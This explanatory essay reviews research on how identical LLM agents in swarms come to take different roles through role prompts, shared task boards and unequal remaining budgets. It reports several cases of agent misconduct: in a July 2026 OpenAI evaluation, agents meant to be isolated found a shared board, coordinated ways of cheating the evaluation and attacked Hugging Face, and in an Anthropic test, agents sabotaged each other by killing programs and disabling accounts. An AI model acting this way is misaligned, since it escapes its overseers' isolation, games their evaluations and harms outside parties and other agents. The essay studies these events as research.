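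Agents can behave differently from one another and still fail at their task. With Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, agents had lasting differences in 86% of control groups and 92% of persona groups, but only 11% and 14% of these groups reached the target. All five models are now old, and current ones may need less help to coordinate, or a different kind of help.

### Free teams, set roles and a chief executive

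Building software needs many kinds of work, unlike a guessing game, which has only one kind of move. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository for 12 hours.

Anthropic tried three prompts. The first told the agents to form teams and work together. The second specified which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, and the games were bad in all three cases. They didn't run at human speed, and players would have struggled to understand the interface.

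This is weaker evidence against role prompts than it may seem. If every game is bad, a modest benefit from better organisation may not be visible in the final product. Anthropic also averages its coordination figures over the three prompts, so they can't show whether the chief executive changed how the agents divided the work.

The differences between models were much larger. Anthropic counted the pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the agents merged into the main version. It also measured code sharing, which is roughly the proportion of code in an agent's files that others wrote. An agent that wrote 80 of a file's 100 lines would score 0.2 for that file.

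Agents on the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but got in each other's way. In swarms of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and completed few of them. They often abandoned changes that conflicted with another agent's. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code.

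A role prompt can tell agents to work as a team, but it can't give them the skill of fitting their changes into code written by others. That skill came from the model's weights, or from instructions and tools that could replace it. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview also divided the labour by keeping to separate files, whichever prompt they had. This reduces conflicts, but it doesn't mean any agent has specialised in a kind of work.

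### Style, behaviour and results

A role label most reliably changes an agent's style. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested twelve personas on six language models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. When they asked for an email requesting feedback on a financial report, a model with a writing persona added a subject line and a list of specific questions, which raised its mark from 7 to 9 out of 10. Another language model marked the answers. Expert personas raised the marks in five of eight categories but lowered them in coding.

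Personas lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. An agent can therefore sound more like an expert while getting more facts wrong. But models trained to imitate another model's reasoning scored higher in reasoning, coding and science with any persona, whether or not it matched the subject, so the extra text may have mattered more than the profession. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) also found no consistent gain from role prompts across subjects, and for one model, Qwen3, the result depended on the language of the prompt.

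A role label changes an agent's behaviour when it implies a different choice from the one the model would otherwise make. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. In *Beyond Division of Labor*'s mathematics experiment, role text stopped most agents from proposing their own final answer.

Whether results improve depends on whether the task needed that behaviour. Refusing more often is an improvement if the requests are harmful, and holding back an answer is not if the group needed more attempts. Labels that only separate the agents can help when copies keep colliding, which is the likeliest reason that personas helped the Gemini and Qwen3 groups. (Mixing personas can also affect the accuracy of votes and debates, where the errors matter more than the jobs.)

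Assigned roles can also hinder a capable model. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* compares two ways of organising 16 agents. In one, a coordinator assigned the roles and the agents worked in parallel. In the other, the agents worked one after another, and each read the finished work of those before it and chose its own role. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen roles received a quality score of 0.875 from a model judge, compared with 0.767 for assigned roles. Gains on DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5 were similar. But the agents that chose their roles also saw more of each other's work, which alone could explain the gain.

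In a separate test with eight agents, choosing their own roles helped Sonnet 4.6 slightly (0.594 versus 0.574 with fixed roles) and hurt GLM-5 (0.519 versus 0.574). Weaker models may therefore benefit more from a role someone else has worked out. In the same series of experiments, eight agents invented 5,006 different role names, so most of the names probably described a single task rather than a recurring pattern of work.

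The evidence on bare labels comes mostly from old or small models: GPT-4o-mini in the data-science study, GPT-4.1 in the guessing game, and mainly small open-weight models in Hu and colleagues' tests. Anthropic's game-building experiment and *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* used newer models, but neither tested a label separately from instructions about how to organise the work. Hu and colleagues found that personas improved safety more, and reduced knowledge more, in models with more training in following system prompts. If that trend holds, labels will affect current models more strongly, and a badly chosen label could do more harm.

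## How does shared state lead identical agents into different jobs?

In the bank-statement project, A, B and C took different jobs because each read the task board at a different stage of the work. But a shared board doesn't always give copies lasting roles. If every copy takes the first unclaimed task, a copy that has just written a test is no more likely than the others to write the next test. A role forms only if something keeps bringing a copy back to the same kind of work.

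### The read-claim-post loop

An agent working from a shared board repeats four steps:

1. It reads the board, which shows claims, finished work and anything still missing.
2. It picks a gap.
3. It posts a claim so that other agents leave the job alone.
4. It does the work and posts the result, along with any new tasks it has discovered.

The third and fourth steps change what the next agent reads. Heylighen's *Stigmergy* describes the same principle in ant trails, where the environment "stores the results of past actions and channels future ones". A trail draws more ants to the same food, but a claim sends other agents elsewhere. Agents can also post things that attract others, such as news of a promising bug, so a board may spread a group out or bunch it together.

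Some software has this loop built in. Oracle's *Swarm* describes a system in which each agent takes the next task it is qualified for from a shared queue and may add follow-up tasks for others. The run ends when the queue is empty or the agents reach a maximum number of rounds. Exact copies are all qualified for the same tasks, so nothing in the queue leads them to specialise.

Agents whose roles a designer has already set can also pass work to each other through a board. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a software project in which testing agents report problems, implementation agents propose fixes, and review and merge agents decide which fixes to accept. One prompt sets up the whole arrangement. In *MusicSwarm* (Buehler, 2025), identical models compose a piece by leaving each other cues about harmony and rhythm, but each agent works on its own bar. To tell whether a board creates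 a division of labour, one has to check what the agents were given before they first read it.

### Four agents and a store

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether copies use each other's traces without being told that other agents exist. In each run, four agents on the same model shared a key-value store, which holds values under names that the agents choose. The prompt described the store as a place to save intermediate work. Each agent had at most 20 steps, and at each step it could list the names, read an entry, write one or submit its answer.

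Two of the four agents each held half of one calculation. In one run, agent 0 had to add up the digits of 861298, and agent 2 had to add up those of 659838. The answer for both was the product of the two sums, but neither had the other's number. The other two agents had problems they could solve alone.

All four agents began by listing the store and found it empty. Each then saved its own result. Agent 0 wrote 34 and agent 2 wrote 39. When these two listed the store again, each saw an entry named after the value it was missing. They read each other's entries, checked the store once more and submitted 34 × 39, or 1,326.

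When two GPT-6 Astra agents shared a store, both submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and got 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store instead, with the same prompt and commands, the result was 0 of 50 in both experiments, so the agents' success depended on sharing the store.

The agents were probably not trying to help each other. At least one of the pair saved its result in all 50 runs, whether the store was shared or private. Abrahamsson and colleagues also searched the recorded reasoning of 381 agents that had read another agent's entry, and only 21 mentioned another party. An agent's private notes can coordinate a group if others happen to read them. In July 2026, some agents in OpenAI's test environments even used a package cache as a noticeboard.

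When the prompt told each agent to "check your workspace again before submitting", GPT-6 Astra agents read an entry written by another agent in 50 of 50 runs. Without this instruction, they did so in 1 of 50 runs in both versions of the experiment. The agents holding the two halves still listed the store at the start, when it was empty, but none listed it again after its partner had written something. They also saved their own results less often. At least one of the pair did so in only 28 runs in one version and 23 in the other.

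Models also differed in how often their agents saved results for each other. In the original experiment, at least one of the pair saved a result in every valid run with Claude Haiku 4.5, in 9 of 50 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and in none of 100 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. But when the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents solved at least 48 of 50 runs, so they could use saved results even though they rarely saved any themselves. A shared store that works well for copies of one model may therefore be nearly useless for copies of another.

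However, each agent's job came from its task text, which gave one number to agent 0 and the other to agent 2. Swapping the texts would have swapped the jobs, whatever was in the store. The experiment shows that copies use each other's work, which the read-claim-post loop depends on. Testing whether the loop produces different jobs requires agents that start with the same task and can choose what to do.

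### Forty-five agents and a forum

Anthropic's 45 security agents started with the same task. Each could decide where to look for flaws in the fifteen projects and discuss the search on the forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Anthropic compared this swarm with independent agents that it assigned to particular parts of the code. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

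| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where they searched | Wherever they chose | Assigned places in the core code |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

Much of the threefold difference in yield comes from where the agents looked. Roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core directories, where the independent agents had to stay. The swarm found about 133 flaws in the core, or five per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure. Five may be too low for the swarm's yield in the core, because the swarm spent some of its tokens elsewhere. The independent agents' yield is also imprecise, because it is based on only 21 findings.

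Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. Those 12 were more than half of the 21 flaws the independent agents found, but the swarm missed the other nine despite using about four times as many tokens. Agents that search wherever flaws seem easiest to find may neglect places they would have searched if assigned to them.

The swarm's agents specialised in particular kinds of flaw, but this doesn't show that specialising helped them find more. They were also free to choose where to search, had a forum where they could avoid repeating work, and ran for much longer. A group of generalists with the same advantages might have done as well. The forum and the prompt weren't enough on their own to find many flaws, since a similar swarm running on Opus 4.8 found only 41.

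To test specialisation, researchers could let the agents settle into their specialities and then make half of them swap. If the reassigned agents then found fewer flaws per token, their experience was probably useful. Turning off the forum while leaving the agents free to search anywhere would separately test whether communication helped. Anthropic predicts that specialised, coordinated agents will come to outperform uncoordinated search, but this experiment can't settle the question.

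### How a job becomes a role

Tools may help explain why the security agents kept to particular kinds of flaw. Each agent had its own virtual machine and built some tools for itself. An agent that has written a program to feed damaged files to other software and detect crashes, for example, can run it on the next project within minutes, while another agent would have to write one first. In the response-threshold model, the tool lowers that agent's threshold for the job, and claiming the job removes the stimulus for the other agents.

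The advantage shrinks if the agent posts its tool on the forum with instructions, because any other copy of the agent can then use it. Sharing tools therefore makes agents easier to replace and less likely to remain specialists. Designers may still prefer sharing, because the group loses less when one agent stops.

Naming an agent as a job's owner can keep the job with that agent for longer than a claim, which normally ends when the task does. Suppose the board in the bank-statement project has the line "importer: A". B finds a bug in the importer and sends it to A instead of fixing it. A reads more of the importer's code to fix the bug, while B still knows little about that code. The line on the board has therefore widened the difference between them, and A is better prepared for the next importer bug.

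That line on the board would also preserve A's role if the woman cleared A's context. A would only need to know its own name to find it beside the importer, read the code and carry on.

In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) tested an extreme version of this idea. They ran groups of three agents for 100 cycles and gave them no memory of earlier cycles. The system prompt was "You are a curious and creative agent. Explore and play!", and each cycle began with an instruction to continue their work. The agents could look up their own IDs, send messages and use a shared text store. The letters and digits in each entry gradually turned to nonsense, and the system deleted the entry after about 16 cycles.

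An agent had to infer from the store what its "work" was. In one log, an agent found an entry called "creative_journal" and treated it as its own journal, though it couldn't remember writing anything. Because old text decayed, the agents could keep a project going only by reading it and writing it out again. Some names and phrases lasted well beyond 16 cycles.

Jones and Hauert report that the agents allocated roles among themselves, but this is weak evidence about identical agents because the division of labour could have come from differences between the models. Some groups had two agents on Kimi and one on Gemini, and the others had one each on Claude, Kimi and Gemini. These models already had different habits. For example, Claude and Kimi usually checked their inboxes, while Gemini did so only about a quarter of the time.

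In four of Jones and Hauert's runs, the agents kept long texts under a few names. In another four they wrote a fresh set of entries for each cycle, and in two they created hundreds of descriptive names and often never read the contents again. Both mixes of models produced all three patterns, so groups with the same starting configuration can develop different ways of working, perhaps because later agents continue whatever they find in the store. Roles might also develop differently in this way, but the three patterns describe whole groups and don't distinguish one agent's work from another's.

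### SwarmWorld and the names of roles

Pal, Wang and Buehler (2026) studied role formation in a much larger group. In their simulation, hundreds of initially identical agents build devices from materials they find (summarised in Envisioning's *SwarmWorld*, 2026). Each agent observes only its own surroundings. It can design a device and write its control program, but the simulator determines whether the device works. The researchers then remove the agents and test the devices under disturbances the agents never encountered.

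Devices stay in the world, so later agents can inspect them, run their programs or improve them. Most reuse began with an agent seeing a device rather than hearing about it from another agent. The agents follow the read-claim-post loop but do very little claiming. When they see a finished device, they can tell that one need has already been met, and they may find something to repair or extend.

According to Envisioning, the agents became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators. Downes (2026) quotes the researchers' own list, which is explorers, builders, maintainers and cultural brokers. Nobody assigned these roles, so the names describe what the agents did, whether or not the agents thought of themselves that way.

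Labels of this kind depend on the threshold the researcher chooses. An agent might count as a maintainer if it repairs more than it builds, or only if it repairs almost exclusively. Some agents will also look like specialists by chance. Suppose 300 agents each take ten actions, choosing at random among four kinds of work every time. About 24 of them will do the same kind of work at least six times and so could be classed as specialists, even though none has any lasting tendency.

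A better test would label the agents by their work in the first half of a run and check whether the labels predict their work in the second. The labels would not predict the later work of agents that act at random. They would predict the work of real specialists unless the group's needs had changed, as they did in SwarmWorld. Envisioning reports that agents' roles changed as the group's technology matured. This makes sense if agents respond to gaps, since a world full of devices needs more maintenance than an empty one. An agent that explores for half a run and then maintains devices has held two roles, because it kept each job much longer than an agent that switches tasks every few steps.

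*Project Sid* (2024) followed agents over time in the video game Minecraft, all with the same personality and the goal of creating an efficient village. Agents with a "social awareness" module, which let them form profiles of other agents' goals, took on different roles and largely kept them. Without the module, agents took on similar roles that didn't last. Both groups shared a world, so a shared world was not enough on its own to produce lasting, distinct roles. The module may have helped because agents need some idea of what others are doing before they can find work that no one else is doing. The models were much older than today's, and newer ones may infer what others are doing without a special module.

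*Project Sid* measured the mix of roles with entropy, which is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of agents in each role. If every agent farms, the entropy is 0. If a quarter each farm, mine, build and guard, it is 2 bits. But it is also 2 bits if the agents rotate through these four jobs every ten minutes. Entropy describes the group at one moment, so showing that roles last requires tracking individual agents as well.

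Pal, Wang and Buehler also compared SwarmWorld's societies with isolated agents, whose best result was kept from many separate searches. The societies produced a broader and more resilient collection of devices, while isolated search remained competitive at finding the single strongest device. They call this a "bounded form of swarm advantage" (quoted by Downes). Many separate attempts may therefore work well for someone who needs one excellent design, but a shared world helps when the group has to build and maintain a collection.

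As in Anthropic's experiment, roles are only one possible reason for the advantage. Agents in a society could copy and repair each other's devices, which isolated agents couldn't do, and this might have helped even if every agent did a bit of everything. To measure what roles add, the researchers would need to keep the shared devices and make the agents change jobs at random.

### When the board misleads

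The loop works only if the board is accurate when an agent reads it, but agents take time to post. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' digit-sum run, the four agents listed the store within eight seconds of each other and wrote their first entries about 40 seconds later. If they had been choosing from a task board, all four would have seen every task marked as free.

Staggering the starts doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 30 agents each return for a new task every 20 minutes, at random times, so that on average one of them reads the board every 40 seconds. If an agent takes 40 seconds to post its claim, the chance that at least one other agent reads the board before the claim appears is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Cutting the delay to four seconds reduces this to about 10%. In Carlini's compiler project, the version-control software rejected a second claim on the same task, which is more reliable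 than shortening the delay.

Claims can also stay up too long. If an agent crashes, runs out of budget or fails to mark its task as finished, the others will avoid a job that nobody is doing. A designer can make claims expire unless the agent renews them, much as entries in Jones and Hauert's store disappeared unless an agent rewrote them. The time limit has to be long enough that a second agent doesn't start a job the first is still doing, but short enough that abandoned jobs don't sit untouched for long.

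Agents can accidentally destroy each other's traces. In the digit-sum run, the two agents with self-contained problems both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term". The first wrote 52 and the second replaced it with 77. When the first agent read the entry back, it could work out the answer to its own problem, so it recognised that 77 was wrong and submitted 52.

GPT-5 nano agents had this trouble more often in a version of the experiment with different wording. They read values written by other agents 76 times, but in 61 of these cases the agent was looking for its own earlier entry, which another agent had overwritten. Many of the entries had names such as "calc" and "temp". A researcher who counted only the reads might have mistaken these collisions for cooperation. Claims could be overwritten in the same way. If two agents each write their name under "owner", only the second name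 remains, and the first agent may carry on without noticing. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving agents separate name spaces and recording who wrote each entry.

Mistakes are harder to catch when an agent can't check what it reads. If agent 2 had written 38 instead of 39, agent 0 couldn't have noticed, because it didn't have agent 2's number. Both would have submitted 34 × 38, or 1,292, and their matching answers would have seemed to confirm the result. *Instant Software Factories* uses a merge gate, a check that every change must pass before it enters the shared code, partly because errors can spread through teams that lack central verification. But if the agent at the gate is a copy of the others, it may accept the same mistakes.

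An agent may also post orders that it has no authority to give. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents could leave lasting texts for others to find. One text read, "All beings must report to (0,6)", and another contained a threat against agents that collaborated without authorisation. When an agent reads such a text, the text enters its context and may influence its next step much as a real assignment would.

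Agents may also see another agent's work as an obstacle. Anthropic gave three copies of an agent the same program to translate, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. They shared one machine, and each kept finding its work undone. The agents soon assumed that the interference was deliberate and began to sabotage each other, for example by killing competing programs or disabling accounts. No division of labour could have satisfied all three instructions. Agents running on Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, but most runs on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

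Claims can also be too effective. Tyson (2026), in *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'*, reports that 50-agent teams failed after falling into "paralyzing bureaucracy". The agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026) adds that they created roles such as "sole fertilizer operator" and asked permission for trivial actions. They never established a sustainable food supply. If only one agent may spread fertiliser, every field has to wait for it, even when the other 49 could do the job.

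## How do remaining budgets change the jobs agents take?

In the bank-statement project, A built the last feature because it had 90,000 tokens left and B had only 20,000, though both ran the same model with the same prompt. An agent that has almost used up its budget loses little by dropping its own work to help others. An agent with days left can start work that is slow to produce results, such as organising a group.

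The clearest real case is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents with little budget left volunteered for risky experiments and some with large budgets became coordinators. This was not a controlled experiment. Researchers have tested whether agents notice and use their budgets, but none of the studies below gave copies different remaining budgets to see which roles they took.

### A model of volunteering

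The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an agent with budget b left finishes its own task with probability

p(b) = 1 − e^(−0.1b)

An agent with remaining budget b has probability p(b) of finishing its own task. Each extra unit of budget raises this probability, but by less than the unit before. The group wants one agent to run an experiment that will end that agent's run. The agent that runs it expects to lose p(b) times the value of its own task, so it volunteers only if the result is worth more to it than that.

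Suppose the result is worth 0.4 times as much as the agent's own task. An agent with b = 2 has an 18% chance of finishing its task, so it joins. An agent with b = 20 has an 86% chance, so it declines. Agents switch from joining to declining where p(b) = 0.4, at a budget of about 5.1.

If the agent's own task is impossible, p is zero and budget no longer matters. Joining takes nothing away from the agent's own task, so it joins if it values the result at all. Agents are often unsure whether a task is possible, and the last column of the table shows the effect of this doubt.

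| Budget left | Chance of finishing a task that is certainly possible | Chance of finishing a task that is 40% likely to be possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.35 |

In the middle column, agents with 2 or 5 units join and those with 10 or 20 decline. In the last column they all join, because every chance is below 0.4. Even an agent with a large budget can therefore join if it seriously doubts its own task. A lower risk has a similar effect. If the experiment ends the run only a quarter of the time, the agent with 20 units expects to lose about 0.22 of its task's value, and it joins too.

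Coordinating suits agents with a large remaining budget. Suppose an agent has to spend 4 units reading the board before it can hand out useful work. With 2 units left, it runs out before it can start coordinating. With 20, it has 16 left for coordinating and will still be running when the results come back. However, an agent with 20 units and a task it can finish has a good reason to work on that task instead. The most likely coordinators are agents with plenty of budget whose own task is already finished or looks hopeless. They would lose nothing themselves by volunteering, but the group would lose a long-running worker.

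### Roles in the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation found a shared message board, used it to work on ways of cheating, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

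About 1,200 agents used the board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had started them in batches with different budgets, and some could run for many days. No designer had given them roles on the board, because they weren't supposed to be in contact.

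Remaining budget probably decided which of two agents with the same task would lead the work. The first, which had founded the board, had concluded that the task was impossible. About ten hours later, the second introduced itself, mentioned that it had a much larger budget left and asked for the founder's notes. The founder posted them as a file, reasoning that the newcomer "can take over research", and the notes saved the newcomer from repeating some of the founder's checks. The founder still did some work afterwards, using part of its remaining budget to test another agent's results.

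The successor became one of the board's main coordinators. It saw "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Its share was closer to 20% at first and fell to about 5% two days later, as other coordinators became more active. Agents often passed on parts of the work it assigned them. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 48%.

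Some agents owned a workstream, a line of work with its own goal. The coordinator gave one project to several owners in turn and asked another agent to find out why the agents' containers (the isolated environments they ran in) sometimes restarted. Agents could also own a single shared file. In one case a file disappeared and its owner didn't answer, so a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then put up its own copy. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and left the file alone, so the job changed hands without a coordinator reassigning it.

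The coordinator often chose an agent with plenty of budget left to recruit others for risky experiments, and the recruiter then approached agents with little left. A recruiter needs time to find candidates, persuade them and wait for the results, while a volunteer may need only enough budget for one test.

Many of the volunteers were close to the end of their budgets. When one agent proposed a new kind of test, several others that had almost run out tried it soon afterwards. Another agent asked a volunteer to risk its small remaining budget on a test that might crash its container. The volunteer agreed, and its record ends immediately after the test. When it didn't report back, the others began to warn each other not to repeat the test.

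Agents sometimes mentioned their budgets when they offered help or asked for it, so others could take them into account. In its reasoning, an agent that later became an important coordinator also noted, "We have [large budget] and can help broader ecosystem". (The brackets replace a figure that OpenAI removed.) Another reasoned that its large budget left it free to do exploratory research.

### Budget or a lost cause?

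One volunteer had a very large budget left, which doesn't fit a simple rule that agents with small budgets volunteer. It worried that ending its run early would be a poor trade, but other agents urged it to go ahead. It also believed it could no longer pass its own task, and eventually reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero". This fits the model if p was close to zero, since budget then makes no difference to how much the agent itself can lose. But the group may have chosen badly, because it gave up an agent that could have kept working for a long time.

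Near the end of its run, another agent dropped a risky test it had planned. The test was a more ambitious version of a kind it had suggested and others had tried. Shortly before submitting, the agent estimated that the test would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might have a 20% chance of spoiling its submission. It thought it already had an answer that would probably pass, so it needed very little more budget to finish. The formula for p(b) leaves out progress, so it would wrongly imply that such an agent has little to lose. A better model would compare the remaining budget with the remaining work.

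Social pressure also mattered. One agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent decided to go ahead, partly for "continuity and fairness", but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment. A model that compares only the two outcomes does not account for an earlier promise.

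The incident is weak evidence about the effect of budget, because agents with little budget left often also believed that their task was lost. Recruiters deliberately approached agents with small budgets, so these agents might not have volunteered without being asked. Long-running agents also have more time to send assignments, so they would send more even if every agent spent the same share of its time coordinating.

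The record is also limited to one uncontrolled case, and OpenAI removed the exact budgets, so outside readers can't plot them against the agents' roles. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for much of the analysis, though they describe such agents as often unreliable and the same model had taken part in the incident. A researcher told the investigators that earlier training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators did not examine how much this mattered. Agents without that training might have ignored the board or kept their budgets for themselves.

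Even if budgets produce roles, an agent may not keep the same role for long. Its budget shrinks as it works, so an agent that coordinates early in its run may become a good candidate for a risky test near the end. It can pass the notes to an agent with a longer run ahead, as the founder did, so that the group still has a coordinator.

Different budgets don't correct mistakes that agents share. The agents on the board believed that the evaluation checked their work more strictly than it did, so coordinators, owners and volunteers all worked on a problem that didn't exist. This belief could have come from the shared model, something they had read or each other's messages, but dividing the work did not get rid of it.

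### Whether agents use the budget they have

Showing agents their remaining budget can change how well they use it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested this with agents that answered difficult questions by searching the web. The researchers limited how many times an agent could use each of its two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages. Here are the results for agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro that did not see their remaining budgets:

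| Limit on each tool | Average searches | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added less than half a search on average. The agents usually stopped because they thought they had found the answer or were stuck, so most of the larger budget went unused.

Liu and colleagues then added a tracker that showed the agent how many times it had used each tool and how many uses remained. With a limit of 10, agents with the tracker reached 12.8% accuracy, about the same as agents without it at a limit of 100. With a limit of 100, the tracker raised accuracy to 14.6%. However, the tracker also included advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels, so some of the gain may have come from the advice. The models are now old, and each agent worked alone.

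To judge its chances of finishing a job, an agent needs to know both its remaining budget and how much more the job will take. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents know the second. They recorded complete runs, replayed each run up to a certain step and asked the same model how much more budget it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. The study covered five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, in four environments. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the estimates were too low more often than too high.

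They were also slow to detect failure. In runs that eventually failed, their predictions of success stayed above 70% even after they had used 60% of the budget, and they usually signalled failure only in the last fifth. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping when a model reported that the task was impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs.

This kind of optimism would make agents volunteer later than the model above predicts. An agent that underestimates the tokens it needs by half will act as if its budget were twice as large, so it would start volunteering at about 2.6 units instead of 5.1. With 4 units left, it would keep its own task even though it has only a 33% chance of finishing.

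Agents make the opposite mistake with time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent models how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed separate runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too high for 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's for 63%. Sol typically overestimated by a factor of three. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that agents' estimates before starting a task were five to ten times too high. In the volunteering model, an agent that overestimated by a factor of three would give up on its own task with as many as 15 units left. A group with a time limit might therefore get volunteers too early, while a group with a token limit might get them too late. The token and time experiments used different models and tasks, so the contrast may not come from the type of budget alone.

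### Working for as long as asked

*AgentTime* also tested whether agents would work for as long as they were asked to. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each agent on every task three times, requesting a different working time in each run. The requested times ranged from one minute to 60 hours, and the longest for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. Nothing forced an agent to stop at the requested time.

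| Model | Runs within 5% of the requested time | How much longer it ran when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as it estimated the task needed, except on open-ended work, where there was always something to improve. When the researchers swapped the harnesses of Fable and Astra on some tasks, most of the difference between the two remained, so it comes mainly from the models. Different time budgets might therefore change the behaviour of Fable copies less than that of Astra copies.

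An agent can also use up its time without doing anything useful. In 74 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent rechecked earlier work, and in 14 it went to sleep after apparently finishing. For all three models, the longest request produced the same score as the shortest on nearly two thirds of tasks and a better one on only about a quarter. An agent with a long run may therefore have a lot more time than its own task needs. In a swarm, it could use the spare time to coordinate or to review other agents' work, but these agents worked alone.

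Agents also need some way to tell how much time has passed. When the researchers asked them how long their finished runs had taken, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07, but by a factor of 5.4 after they removed timestamps and other clues from the record. An agent that must decide when to hand over its notes should therefore be able to see a clock or a running total.

### Budgets that agents can give away

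*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai et al., 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of how budgets create roles. In it, four copies of Qwen3.8-27B had to make a decision together. Each agent held some facts that the others lacked, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong answer. Each agent could either read one message from the others or give this reading budget to another agent.

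In about a third of runs, one agent collected enough reading budget to see every fact and became a hub, though no agent had been assigned that role in a prompt. Letting agents transfer budget raised the groups' accuracy from 50% to 68%. When the agents could also plan before reading, accuracy reached 82%, close to the 86% that groups achieved when the researchers gave one agent the whole reading budget.

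In another test, a cap stopped any one agent from reading everything. The agents then built relays, in which some agents passed facts on to others. On this test's tasks, accuracy was 57% when agents could forward only their own facts and 69% when they could form relays. The weights were the same in both cases, so the budget rule changed how these copies divided the work.

Of the six models He and colleagues tested, only Qwen3.8-27B regularly formed hubs. Agents on gpt-oss-120b formed them in fewer than 5% of runs, and the other four models never did. Self-organised groups of Qwen3.8-27B agents used nearly twice as many tokens as groups with a designed hub. About two thirds of those tokens went to coordination, mostly negotiating transfers and waiting for the hub.

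These agents started with equal budgets, which their own actions made unequal. The budget covered only reading, and a run ended after one decision, so an agent had no time to develop a recurring pattern of work. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent with a long run left tends to become a coordinator, or whether one near its end tends to volunteer.

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) placed five agents, running on different small models, in a simulated economy. Each agent had an energy budget, which it spent on every token it generated and refilled by answering questions. An agent that ran out of energy shut down until another agent donated some. When the prompt told agents to maximise the group's total energy instead of their own, they donated energy to restart others and sometimes shut themselves down by doing so. In the volunteering model, this prompt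 would raise the value an agent puts on helping the group.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of budget, because an agent's energy depended on its model size and its earlier choices. Larger models lost more energy per token, and they still used the most energy in a version where Hansen and colleagues removed that difference.

Neither experiment tests whether unequal remaining budgets lead copies to take on different lasting roles. The budget-awareness studies can't test it either, because their agents worked alone.

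### An experiment with random budgets

A direct test would assign budgets at random to otherwise identical agents. Suppose twelve agents start together with the same model, prompt and tools. The harness gives 50,000 tokens each to four agents chosen at random, 200,000 each to another four and 800,000 each to the rest. Each agent has its own puzzle to solve in a closed test environment, and all of them share a message board.

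The board also lists work that helps the whole group. An agent can hand out jobs, check other agents' solutions or run a test that gives everyone a useful clue but ends that agent's own run. The prompt explains these options without recommending any of them. Budgets were assigned at random, so if agents with 50,000 tokens run the test more often than those with 800,000, differences in model, task or starting time can't easily explain it.

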